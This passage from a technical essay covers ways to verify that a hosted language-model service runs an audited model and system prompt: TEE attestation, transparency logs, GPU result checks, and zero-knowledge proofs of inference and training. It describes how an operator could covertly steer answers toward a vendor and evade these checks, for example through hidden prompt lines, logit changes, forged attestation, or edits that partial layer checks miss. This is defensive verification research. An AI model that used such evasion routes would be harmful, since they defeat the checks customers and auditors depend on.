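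A measurement also describes what the machine loaded and may miss later changes. If the measured program accepts new instructions over the network, an operator can send it a slanted prompt after it passes attestation. The program should refuse any prompt, adapter or setting whose hash isn't on its approved list, and nobody should be able to log in and change the program. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) states that administrators can't open a command line on the machines that run its service.

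Many system prompts contain varying details, such as the date or the customer's language, so a hash of the full text would differ for almost every request. A host can instead hash a template and the code that fills in its blanks. The blanks need limits, because the operator could put a recommendation for vendor A in one that accepts any text.

Search results are harder to cover because they change constantly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that a complete document search, including its database, ran only 6% to 7% slower inside Intel's TEE than without protection. That would work for a fixed collection of software reviews. For live web pages, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that a TEE can show where a page came from but not whether it is accurate. If vendor A wrote the page, the TEE would deliver A's advertising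 unaltered.

### Reproducible builds and public logs

A measurement is a hash, so customers can't tell from reading it whether the software adjusts logits. The host can publish its source code, but customers then need to check that this code produced the measured program. They can do so if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same file and therefore the same hash. Without a reproducible build, a hidden change could be mistaken for a harmless difference between builds, as it could with converted copies of a model.

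The host also has to publish its approved measurements in a way that stops it from showing different ones to different people. Otherwise, it could give one customer the measurement of a slanted program as the official value and give auditors another. A transparency log, like the one Sigstore keeps for signed models, guards against this because the host can add entries but can't remove them without being noticed.

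Such logs often arrange their entries in a tree of hashes. The log hashes each pair of entries together, then each pair of results, until a single hash at the top represents the whole list. To confirm that a measurement is on the list, the client needs only one neighbouring hash from each level. For a list of about a million entries, that is

$$\log_2(1{,}048{,}576) = 20$$

hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash takes 32. The client doesn't have to download the list. However, customers and auditors do have to compare the top hash from time to time, since a dishonest host could keep two separate logs.

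Apple promised a log of this kind when it announced Private Cloud Compute. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Apple devices will send data only to machines that attest to running publicly listed software. Apple could still release a version with a hidden preference, but it would have to list that version publicly, where researchers could find it. The protection therefore depends on how closely researchers examine each release.

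### Connecting an audit to the running model

For an open-weight model, the shop owner can calculate the correct hash from a verified download. A closed developer won't release its weights, but Cai and colleagues note that the serving program can be open while the model stays private. The program would show that "Model X" always refers to weights with the same hash. This check reveals a substitution or an unannounced update, but nothing about the model's opinions.

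An independent auditor could add that information. The developer gives the auditor access to the weights on a secure machine. The auditor calculates their hash, $H$, and tests that exact copy for hidden objectives, political slant and favouritism toward vendors. The auditor also reads the system prompt and calculates its hash, $P$. The audit report gives both hashes. When the shop owner uses the service, the client software checks that the attested machine has loaded weights with hash $H$ and a prompt with hash $P$.

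The developer could then no longer have one model audited and serve another, and it would still keep its weights secret.

The auditor must calculate the hash personally, since a developer could attach the hash of one file to the results of another. The audited copy has to be the one that customers use. If the developer submits a 16-bit model for audit but serves a 4-bit version, the hashes won't match, and someone has to test the smaller copy or verify the conversion. If a service sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model, the audit must cover both models and the rules for choosing between them.

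If the developer updates its model every two weeks and an audit takes two months, the attested hash will almost never match the one in a completed audit report. The developer could keep the audited version available for customers who want it, or the auditor could test only what changed in each update and publish a shorter report.

If the hashes match, attestation can show that the auditor's findings apply to the running model, but any weaknesses in the audit remain.

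### What existing services let outsiders check

Large companies have mostly adopted TEEs for privacy, to assure people that nobody at the company can read their requests. That is different from promising to run a particular model or to treat vendors fairly.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024, which runs on servers with Apple's own chips. According to Apple, researchers can read the source code of important components, inspect the software that it publishes, and run that software on a Mac. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers demonstration models for this purpose. These models help researchers study how the software handles data, but finding out whether Apple's production model favours vendor A would require testing the production model.

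In June 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says that the new servers combine Intel's confidential virtual machines, NVIDIA's protected GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. NVIDIA describes the models on these servers as custom-built by Apple and Google. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple keeps control of the software, that its devices will trust only versions it has approved, and that it will publish all of those versions for inspection. It also says that the full set of protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple planned to update its security guide later in the year.

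Google announced its own service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025 to run Gemini models for features on its phones. Google publishes the hashes of its server programs in a ledger before those programs handle any traffic. A phone makes an attested connection to a front-end server, which passes the request to other servers. Google's systems check those servers against reference values that Google keeps internally. At launch, users had to trust Google to do this check correctly, though it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release.

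Google also paid NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, for an outside review, which took ten people a total of 100 working days. They examined the system's overall design, its encrypted connections and the hardened platform for Google's own AI chips. The review excluded the phone apps and the AMD-based platform that protects the front-end servers. Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over its provisioning system for the year to April 2026 (Apple's *SOC 3*, 2026). Neither examination covered what the models recommend.

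Meta's Private Processing, which provides AI features in WhatsApp, also uses TEEs to keep messages private. Some smaller companies sell the technology to other businesses. Fortanix's *Apple just made the case for confidential AI for all of us* describes a product that checks evidence from the processor and GPU together before releasing any keys. Fortanix advertises protection for both customers' data and model developers' trade secrets, which would suit a closed developer. A customer would still have to ask whether the evidence includes hashes of the weights and prompt.

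| Service | What outsiders can examine | What they would still need to test for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Published software, a public log, and a version to run with demonstration models | The production model and its instructions |
| Google Private AI Compute | Hashes of server programs and a summary of an outside review | The attestation evidence, the Gemini weights and their instructions |
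| Prototype by Cai and colleagues | The measurement, the connection key and the start-up files, plus a serving program that can check the weights | The system prompt, if it isn't part of the measured software |

Of these, only the prototype was designed to prove which model answers. Google's description mentions hashes of programs but not of weights or prompts. A company that already runs a TEE could add the missing hashes without new hardware, because a measured program can hash a weights file as easily as any other file.

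Some privacy features also make targeted steering harder. Google sends requests through relays run by other companies, which hide the user's internet address, and it checks that a device is entitled to use the service without passing on the user's identity. An operator that can't tell customers apart can't easily steer rich ones more strongly or send auditors to a machine that doesn't steer. It could still steer based on the question. For example, a measured program with a rule about accounting software would apply it to every shop owner who asked about that software, even anonymously.

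Privacy can also get in the way of an audit. If a service deletes each conversation, an auditor has no answers to sample, so customers would have to save and share their own. A system can also protect privacy without verifying its answers. In *Here is a GIFT*, for example, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a TEE-based system that stops a host from reading its customers' data. They deliberately left the correctness of answers out of scope because they assumed users would notice bad ones, but covert steering is designed to go unnoticed.

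### What protection costs

Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting traffic between the CPU and the GPU. The GPU calculates at almost its normal speed once it has the data and its instructions.

| Study | Hardware and model | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | One NVIDIA H100, Llama 3 8B | 15.4% with one request at a time, 2.9% with 64 |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One NVIDIA H100 NVL, Llama 2 7B | 4.4% to 7.5% |
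| Asad and Grunseid | Four NVIDIA B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight NVIDIA B200s, the same model | About 3% |

A busy host should look at the figure for 64 requests, since it serves many customers at once. If a service costs $1 per million tokens and loses a share $\ell$ of its throughput, the same machine must charge

$$\frac{\$1}{1 - \ell}$$

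to earn as much. A 2.9% loss raises the price to about $1.03, and a 15.4% loss raises it to $1.18. Customers would also wait slightly longer for an answer to begin. With 64 requests, Cai and colleagues measured an increase from 68 to 79 milliseconds.

How much protection slows a model down can depend heavily on the software. Asad and Grunseid found that some standard setups lost 30% to 40% of their throughput. Each command sent to the GPU took about 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a simulated model that sent 181 commands for every token, protection made each step 2.4 times slower. When the software recorded all the commands in advance and sent them together, the protected version was 4% slower.

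Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures. However, they compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine and also reported the configurations that performed badly. They didn't measure how long attestation takes or test whether the protection works.

The H100 is also less secure than newer chips. Chrapek and colleagues point out that it doesn't encrypt its memory or its direct links to other GPUs. Models too large for one H100 therefore have to send data between GPUs through the protected processor, which is slow. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, including the B200, encrypt the direct links.

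### Checking the work of an untrusted GPU

A host with ordinary GPUs could keep only the CPU inside a TEE. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, VeriAttn, in which the GPU does the heavy calculation and the TEE checks the results before using them.

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the TEE asks the GPU to multiply $A$ by $B$, and the GPU returns $C$. Repeating the multiplication would defeat the purpose, so the TEE picks a secret list of random numbers, $w$, and checks whether

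$$\left|\,Cw - A(Bw)\,\right| \le \epsilon$$

for every entry. The tolerance $\epsilon$ allows for rounding. For example, take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad w = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The correct product has 19 and 22 in its top row, and both sides of the check give −12.5 for that row. If the GPU returned 23 instead of 22, the left side would be −13.5 and the check would fail. Multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows each takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers, while the check takes about 50 million.

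The method is an adaptation of Freivalds' algorithm, which older systems used for the same purpose. Those systems had to return to the TEE in the middle of each attention step, where a model works out how much each token should draw on the earlier ones. That step includes calculating exponentials, and the random-vector check doesn't work on them. VeriAttn instead uses the fact that multiplying exponentials is the same as adding their exponents. If the inputs are $s_i$ and the GPU returns $y_i$, the TEE picks secret whole numbers $a_i$ and checks that

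$$\log \prod_i y_i^{a_i} \approx \sum_i a_i s_i$$

If the inputs are 1 and 2 and the secret numbers are 3 and 1, both sides should equal 5. If the GPU returned 8 for the second exponential instead of 7.39, the left side would be 5.08. The numbers have to stay secret because anyone who knew them could make the GPU return two errors that cancel out.

Chen and colleagues tested four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. With prompts of 6,000 tokens, VeriAttn started answering 2.6 to 3.4 times sooner than the older method and 3.1 to 5.2 times sooner than a processor doing all the work inside the TEE. They didn't compare it with an unprotected GPU, so the results don't show how much speed a host would lose by switching from one to VeriAttn. Several of the researchers work for a company called Zero Gravity Labs.

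VeriAttn would detect a GPU that returned steered results, unless the changes fell within the tolerance. It doesn't keep the customer's data private from the GPU. It also depends on the processor's TEE being secure.

### When the operator owns the building

TEEs are weakest against someone who has physical possession of the machines, as the operator of a hosted service does. In 2025, academic researchers published several physical attacks that defeated attestation on widely used Intel and AMD server processors. Some of these attacks let a machine without working protection produce reports that passed verification, and the consequences also affected NVIDIA's protected GPUs. An operator that could do this could run any model with any hidden prompt and still show customers a valid signature.

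The chip makers replied that these products are not meant to resist attacks requiring physical access. That is reasonable for a cloud company that wants to protect customers from a hacker or a dishonest employee, since guards and locked rooms deal with much of the remaining risk. It is less reassuring to a shop owner who suspects the cloud company itself, because that company controls who can reach the machines.

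A software update may not fix a weakness in the hardware. Manufacturers can cancel the certificate of a chip whose key has leaked, but only if they find out about the leak. An operator that had extracted a key for its own use would have good reason not to tell them.

Apple's 2026 design relies on at least two independent sources of trust in the hardware and keeps an append-only ledger of the machines, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers*. A key taken from an unlisted machine should therefore be of little use, and breaking one manufacturer's protection shouldn't be enough to forge an attestation. InfoQ reports that DigiCert, which issues digital certificates, also provides attestation independent of Google's own. These measures make forgery harder, but they don't fix the flaws in the chips, and smaller hosts may not have them.

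A customer can also look for a service in which the company that runs the model doesn't own the data centre. For example, when Apple's software runs on Google's servers, Google has physical access but Apple chooses the software. Similarly, a small AI host might rent protected machines from a large cloud company. To bias the answers toward vendor A without changing the attestation, the host would need the cloud company's help or a flaw in the TEE's software. This separation doesn't help if both companies want the same bias, and it doesn't exist if one company owns the model, the software and the data centre.

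Every version of this check requires trusting the manufacturer. According to a comment quoted by InfoQ (2025), the manufacturer holds the TEE's keys and could share them voluntarily or under legal compulsion. Most shop owners needn't worry that a chip maker will forge reports to help sell accounting software, but a government that uses a foreign model on foreign chips might worry more.

Even an imperfect TEE makes cheating harder. On an ordinary server, one employee can add a line to the system prompt in a minute. On a machine that attests to its weights, code and prompt, the same employee would have to get a slanted version past the public log without anyone noticing, or defeat the hardware. Many operators tempted by a small advertising payment would probably not go that far. If an operator has more to gain, a customer would need evidence that remains valid even if someone has tampered with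 the machine. A cryptographic proof of the calculation is meant to provide that evidence.

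## Checking a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced the answer

A host that tampers with its own hardware may be able to forge an attestation, but that wouldn't help it forge a zero-knowledge proof. The host can run the model on any machine, then produce a proof that the answer is the correct result for a particular set of weights. The customer checks the proof on their own computer. The weights stay secret, so in principle the method works for closed models as well as open ones. The main obstacle is how long the proof takes to produce.

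### From the commitment to the check

Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe the usual arrangement. The provider publishes the model's architecture (the number, size and layout of its layers) and a commitment to the weights. The customer sends a prompt and receives an answer with a proof. The customer's software then runs a public procedure:

$$\text{Verify}(A, x, y, C, \pi) \rightarrow \text{accept or reject}$$

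Here $A$ is the architecture, $x$ the prompt, $y$ the answer, $C$ the commitment and $\pi$ the proof. The procedure should accept $\pi$ only if weights matching $C$ turn $x$ into $y$ under $A$.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the properties such a system needs. Completeness means an honest provider can produce a proof that passes. Soundness means a dishonest provider has only a negligible chance of getting a false claim accepted. Zero knowledge means the proof reveals nothing about the weights except that the claim is true. The proof should also be much quicker to check than the original calculation.

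A host might secretly add a line telling the model to call vendor A the safe choice. If the answer differs from what the committed model would write for the shop owner's prompt alone, the host can't prove that the model produced it from that prompt. An auditor can also detect this tampering by replaying the answer with a shared seed, but needs the weights and has to allow for rounding errors.

### Whole numbers in place of decimals

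A proof needs a single correct result for every step, and ordinary serving hardware doesn't round decimals consistently enough to provide one. The provider therefore converts the model's values to whole numbers. *NanoZK* (Zhaohui Wang, 2026) multiplies most values by $2^{15}$ and rounds down, so 0.3 becomes 9,830 and 0.5 becomes 16,384. Multiplying these two whole numbers and dividing by $2^{15}$ gives 4,915, which stands for about 0.15.

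Proof systems also do arithmetic in which numbers wrap around to zero when they reach a large prime, $p$. If $p$ were 101, then 60 × 2 would equal 19, because 120 − 101 = 19. A dishonest provider could exploit this by passing off 19 as a result that should have been 120. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover that uses a prime of about 2.1 billion, which suits fast hardware, and enforces limits on every intermediate value so that none can wrap around unnoticed.

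Converting the model to whole numbers changes it slightly. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, has the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The converted versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and a mathematics test.

The provider has to serve the converted version, because the proof covers that version. Song points out that an honest provider serving the ordinary version will sometimes be unable to prove a genuine answer, because the two versions occasionally choose different tokens.

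### Checking a matrix product at a random point

A proof can check a matrix product without repeating every multiplication. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Yunxiao Wang, 2025) uses such a check for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. This check multiplies the product by one random vector on each side, which reduces the matrix to a single number. It is similar to the random-vector check that VeriAttn performs inside a TEE.

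Suppose the provider claims that $Y$ is the product of an input matrix $X$ and a weight matrix $W$, each with two rows and two columns. For a random number $z$, the vectors are $(1, z^2)$ on the left and $(1, z)$ on the right. The check is whether

$$\begin{aligned} Y_{11} + zY_{12} + z^2Y_{21} + z^3Y_{22} = {} & (X_{11} + z^2X_{21})(W_{11} + zW_{12}) \\ & + (X_{12} + z^2X_{22})(W_{21} + zW_{22}) \end{aligned}$$

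Take

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 13 \\ 6 & 15 \end{pmatrix}$$

and let $z$ be 3. The left side is 4 + 39 + 54 + 405 = 502. The right side is 2 × 13 + 28 × 17, which is also 502. If the provider had changed the 13 to 14, the left side would be 505 and the check would fail.

A provider that knew $z$ in advance could cheat. With $z = 3$, raising the 13 by 3 adds 9 to the left side and lowering the 6 by 1 subtracts 9, so the false matrix passes. The provider must therefore commit to its matrices before it learns $z$. The software can calculate $z$ by hashing the commitments, so that changing a matrix also changes $z$. This technique, called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, means no auditor has to be present to choose the number.

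A false 2-by-2 result can pass for at most three values of $z$, because the difference between the two sides is a polynomial of degree at most three. If $z$ can take $2^{124}$ values, about the number Sable uses for many of its random choices, the chance that a false result passes is negligible.

The check saves much more work for real models. One of the products that Yunxiao Wang tested is a 24-by-7,168 matrix times a 7,168-by-512 matrix. Calculating this product directly takes about 88 million multiplications, whereas the work of checking it grows with the number of entries in the two matrices, which is about 3.8 million.

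### Adding up long sums

Many newer systems prove matrix products with the sumcheck protocol, which lets a customer check the sum of a very long list of numbers without adding them up. According to *Jolt Atlas* (2026), the customer's work grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

Suppose the list is 3, 5, 2, 7 and the provider claims a total of 17. The provider labels the four numbers $f(0,0)$, $f(0,1)$, $f(1,0)$ and $f(1,1)$, then extends $f$ to other inputs by drawing straight lines through them. For example, $f(0,0) = 3$ and $f(1,0) = 2$, so $f(4,0) = -1$.

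The provider first sends the line $g(a) = f(a,0) + f(a,1)$, which is $8 + a$. The customer checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 8 + 9 = 17$ and picks a random number, say 4. The provider now has to show that $f(4,0) + f(4,1) = g(4) = 12$. It sends the line $h(b) = f(4,b)$, which is $-1 + 14b$, and the customer checks that $h(0) + h(1) = -1 + 13 = 12$. The customer picks another random number, say 2, and only has to confirm that $f(4,2) = h(2) = 27$, which the provider proves against its commitment to the list.

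If the provider had claimed a total of 18, its first line would have had to differ from the true one. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so a random choice from a huge set of numbers would almost certainly expose the difference later. A list of a million numbers takes only about 20 rounds. In a matrix product, the list is the small multiplications that make up an entry of the result.

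### Lookup tables and linked layers

Softmax, the formula that turns scores into probabilities, contains exponentials, which don't reduce to a few additions and multiplications of whole numbers. The provider can instead prove that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. In Yunxiao Wang's version, the provider rewrites $e^x$ as a power of two, looks up two raised to the fractional part of the exponent, and halves the result once for each unit in the whole part. To calculate $e^{-1.5}$, it converts the exponent to −2.164, looks up $2^{-0.164} \approx 0.892$, and halves that twice to get 0.223.

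Normalization, which keeps a layer's values at a manageable size, needs a square root. Square roots are awkward to compute in this kind of arithmetic but easy to check. If the provider says that the whole-number root of 30 is 5, the proof only has to show that $5^2 \le 30 < 6^2$.

The provider also has to link the layers' proofs, or it could prove that each layer ran correctly but on unrelated inputs. NanoZK commits to the values between each pair of consecutive layers. The proof for layer 8 shows that the layer's input matches the commitment to layer 7's output and that its weights match the published model. Separate machines can then prove the layers at the same time.

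### What researchers have proved so far

The table includes only calculations that someone actually ran. A pass is one forward pass over a whole text.

| System | What it proved | Proving time and hardware | Proof size and time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | One pass of Llama 2 13B | 803 s, one A100 GPU | About 200 KB |
| zkGPT (2025) | One pass of GPT-2 | 21.8 s, 32 processor threads | 101 KB |
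| ZK-DeepSeek (2025) | One matrix product from DeepSeek-V3, for 24 tokens | 204,138 s, desktop computer | 32–36 KB, 0.3 s |
| NanoZK (2026) | One layer, 128 numbers wide | 94 s, one CPU | About 6 KB, 1.7 s for the attention part |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick (401 billion parameters), 1,024 tokens | About 9 s each in batches of 24, one H100 GPU | 18.8 MB |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s, one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 141 MB, 19 s |

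Yunxiao Wang tested ZK-DeepSeek on selected components but did not prove a complete answer. Proving one matrix product took more than two days. About 95% of that time went on reusable proofs about the weights, so the provider should be able to prove a second product with the same weights in roughly two and a half hours. A full answer requires many such products in every layer. Wang expected a GPU version to be far faster but had not built one.

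NanoZK's figures for GPT-2 are also partly projections. Zhaohui Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128, but GPT-2's layers are 768 wide. The estimate of 68 seconds per GPT-2 layer assumes that a GPU would make the slowest operation at least 15 times faster. In Wang's benchmark, a consumer GPU was never more than about twice as fast as a 32-thread processor at that operation, so the actual time may be longer.

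Generating proofs on ordinary processors is still slow, even for small models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that it took 104 seconds to prove a run of GPT-2 Small on 16 tokens of text, and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large.

FlashProve and Sable, both described in papers from late 2026, are the first systems in the table to handle models of the size people now use. FlashProve comes from Anthropic, and its proofs keep the weights secret. By default, it proves only that one token is the model's top choice after a given text. An optional setting checks every token in a reply against a looser standard. These details come from Solberg, who works for MoonMath.ai and built Sable, the rival system.

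Sable proves every token in a reply, along with the random sampling and the decision to stop, but it isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so the current version suits only open-weight models. Sable's code is public, so others can repeat the measurements.

Proving a 4,096-token request with Sable costs about 6.4 cents in GPU time. At an API price of $1 per million tokens, the request itself would cost 0.4 cents, so the proof would cost about 16 times as much. A customer wouldn't want to pay that for every request, but a provider can save a record of each answer and generate proofs for a random sample later.

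### The estimate of 18 days

The DiFR paper (Karvonen et al.) is much more pessimistic, estimating that proving a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM would take about 18 days, plus 23 days to generate commitments. It credits the calculation to the TOPLOC paper. The calculation multiplies zkLLM's 803 seconds of proving and 986 seconds of commitment by 2,000, as if the provider had to repeat both for every token.

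The commitment fixes the weights, so the provider calculates it once and reuses it until the model changes. It therefore shouldn't be multiplied. Liang and colleagues make the same point about their own system.

The proving time is probably wrong too, because one proof can cover many tokens. As in a replay, a single pass over the finished text gives the model's scores at every position. Solberg puts zkLLM's proving time at 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token. For 13 billion parameters, that is about 0.39 seconds per token, so an 803-second proof would have covered about 2,048 tokens. If so, the provider could prove the scores for a 2,000-token answer with a short prompt in roughly 13 minutes, after a one-time commitment that takes 16 minutes. The provider would also have to prove that it chose each token correctly from those scores.

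Proving longer texts often takes less time per token. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, increasing the text from 4 to 32 tokens multiplied the proving time by only about 1.8. Multiplying the time per token by the number of tokens makes more sense if a system proves each token separately. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites 150 seconds per token for the zkPyTorch system running Llama 3 8B. At that rate, 2,000 separate proofs would take about three and a half days.

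### Checking only some of the layers

An auditor can save time by checking the proofs for a random selection of layers. If one of $L$ layers is wrong and the auditor checks $k$ of them, the chance of catching the error is

$$\frac{k}{L}$$

If an auditor checks 8 of 32 layers at random, the chance of catching a single wrong layer is 25%. If the same layer is wrong in ten answers and the auditor makes a fresh random selection for each, the chance of catching at least one error is $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or about 94%.

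The provider must commit to all the values between layers before it learns which layers the auditor will check. Otherwise, it could tamper only with the layers that won't be checked. NanoZK can rank layers by how strongly changes to them affect the output, so an auditor with little time can start with the most sensitive ones, but a provider could predict that choice. Zhaohui Wang presents partial checking as a way to save effort and says that full soundness requires checking every layer.

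Partial checking works better against substitution than against covert steering. If the host swaps in a different model, nearly every layer will be wrong, so checking even one should be enough. A steering vector may change only one layer, which is the case partial checking is most likely to miss. If the host changes vendor A's logit, the change comes after all the layers, so the auditor should always check the final choice of each token.

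Song's design, FlashProve-Next, checks random pieces of the calculation and tolerates some errors. At its default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the work of proving by about 6.6. Song says the system isn't designed to stop a provider that has done the full calculation from making small changes to the text, and replacing B's name with A's would be such a change.

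### What to include in the statement

A proof covers only what its statement includes. Solberg's system lets the shop owner calculate the commitment to an open-weight model, just as with the hashes used in attestation. For a closed model, an auditor or, as Zhaohui Wang suggests, a trusted public registry has to vouch for the committed weights. The auditor should test the whole-number version of the model, since that is what customers receive.

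The statement also has to include the system prompt. If the customer sees only part of the input, a provider could prove that the right model answered a prompt containing a secret instruction to favour vendor A. Song's solution commits to the hidden prompt and template along with the weights. The provider can keep the prompt private but can't change it without changing the commitment. As with attestation, an auditor would still need to read the prompt.

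Search results need similar treatment. The provider could commit to a fixed collection of documents and prove how it chose from them. This would take extra computation, and neither a proof nor a TEE can show that the documents are accurate.

NanoZK and FlashProve also don't check the random choice of tokens, and NanoZK covers only greedy decoding. As in a replay, the provider shouldn't be free to choose the seed, so Sable calculates it from a number the customer supplies. Sable also proves that the reply ended where the stopping rule requires. FlashProve would accept a reply that the provider had cut short, perhaps just before it mentioned A's drawbacks.

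Gong and colleagues found that when a model's weights are secret, a valid proof doesn't show how much computation the provider used. It shows only that the answer is consistent with the published architecture and the committed weights, so the model may be less substantial than its advertised size suggests. The proof is still mathematically sound, and the finding doesn't apply when the commitment matches publicly available weights. Customers of a closed model therefore still need independent tests to judge its quality, even if every answer comes with a valid proof.

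### Proofs about training

Researchers have also tried to prove how a model was trained. In principle, a developer could commit to the training data, the starting weights and the final weights, then prove that the declared training procedure, run on that data, turns the starting weights into the final ones. Such a proof would have helped in the dispute over Solar Open, where outsiders had to trust Upstage's training records.

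Current systems are far from able to produce complete proofs of this kind for large models. Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen, a system that needs about 15 minutes for each training step on VGG-11, an image-recognition network that is tiny by current standards. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

Fine-tuning is easier to prove because it takes fewer steps and may change only a small adapter. VeriLoRA is one attempt to prove this kind of training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports proving times of two to four minutes per step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A run of 1,000 steps would therefore take 33 to 67 hours to prove. A host could use such a proof to show that its customised model came from a specific open-weight model and a specific set of examples, which comparing the weights can't establish.

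In zkLLMPoT, by Liang and colleagues, the developer proves how the model scores on test texts, without revealing its weights or proving how it was trained. The auditor first chooses a measure and an acceptable range, and the developer commits to the finished weights. The auditor reveals the test texts only after that, so the developer can't train the model to do well on them. The developer then runs the model on the texts and proves the score. For 512 tokens of text, the estimated proving time is 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. These estimates add up benchmarks of the main operations, so a complete proof could take longer.

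An auditor could use this to look for favouritism toward vendor A in a closed model. The score could be the difference in loss, a measure of how unlikely the model finds a text, between two sets of recommendations that are identical except for the vendor's name:

$$v = \mathcal{L}(S_A) - \mathcal{L}(S_B)$$

Suppose each recommendation ends with the name, each name is a single token, and only that token counts toward the loss. An average difference of −0.5 would mean that the model typically gives A's name about 1.65 ($e^{0.5}$) times the probability it gives B's. The developer couldn't hide this by using a different model for the test. However, the result would cover only the texts the auditor chose, so it could miss a preference that appears only in other circumstances.

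A proof that the developer trained the model on exactly the declared examples wouldn't rule out such a preference either, because even lists of numbers that never mention vendor A might pass on a preference for it.
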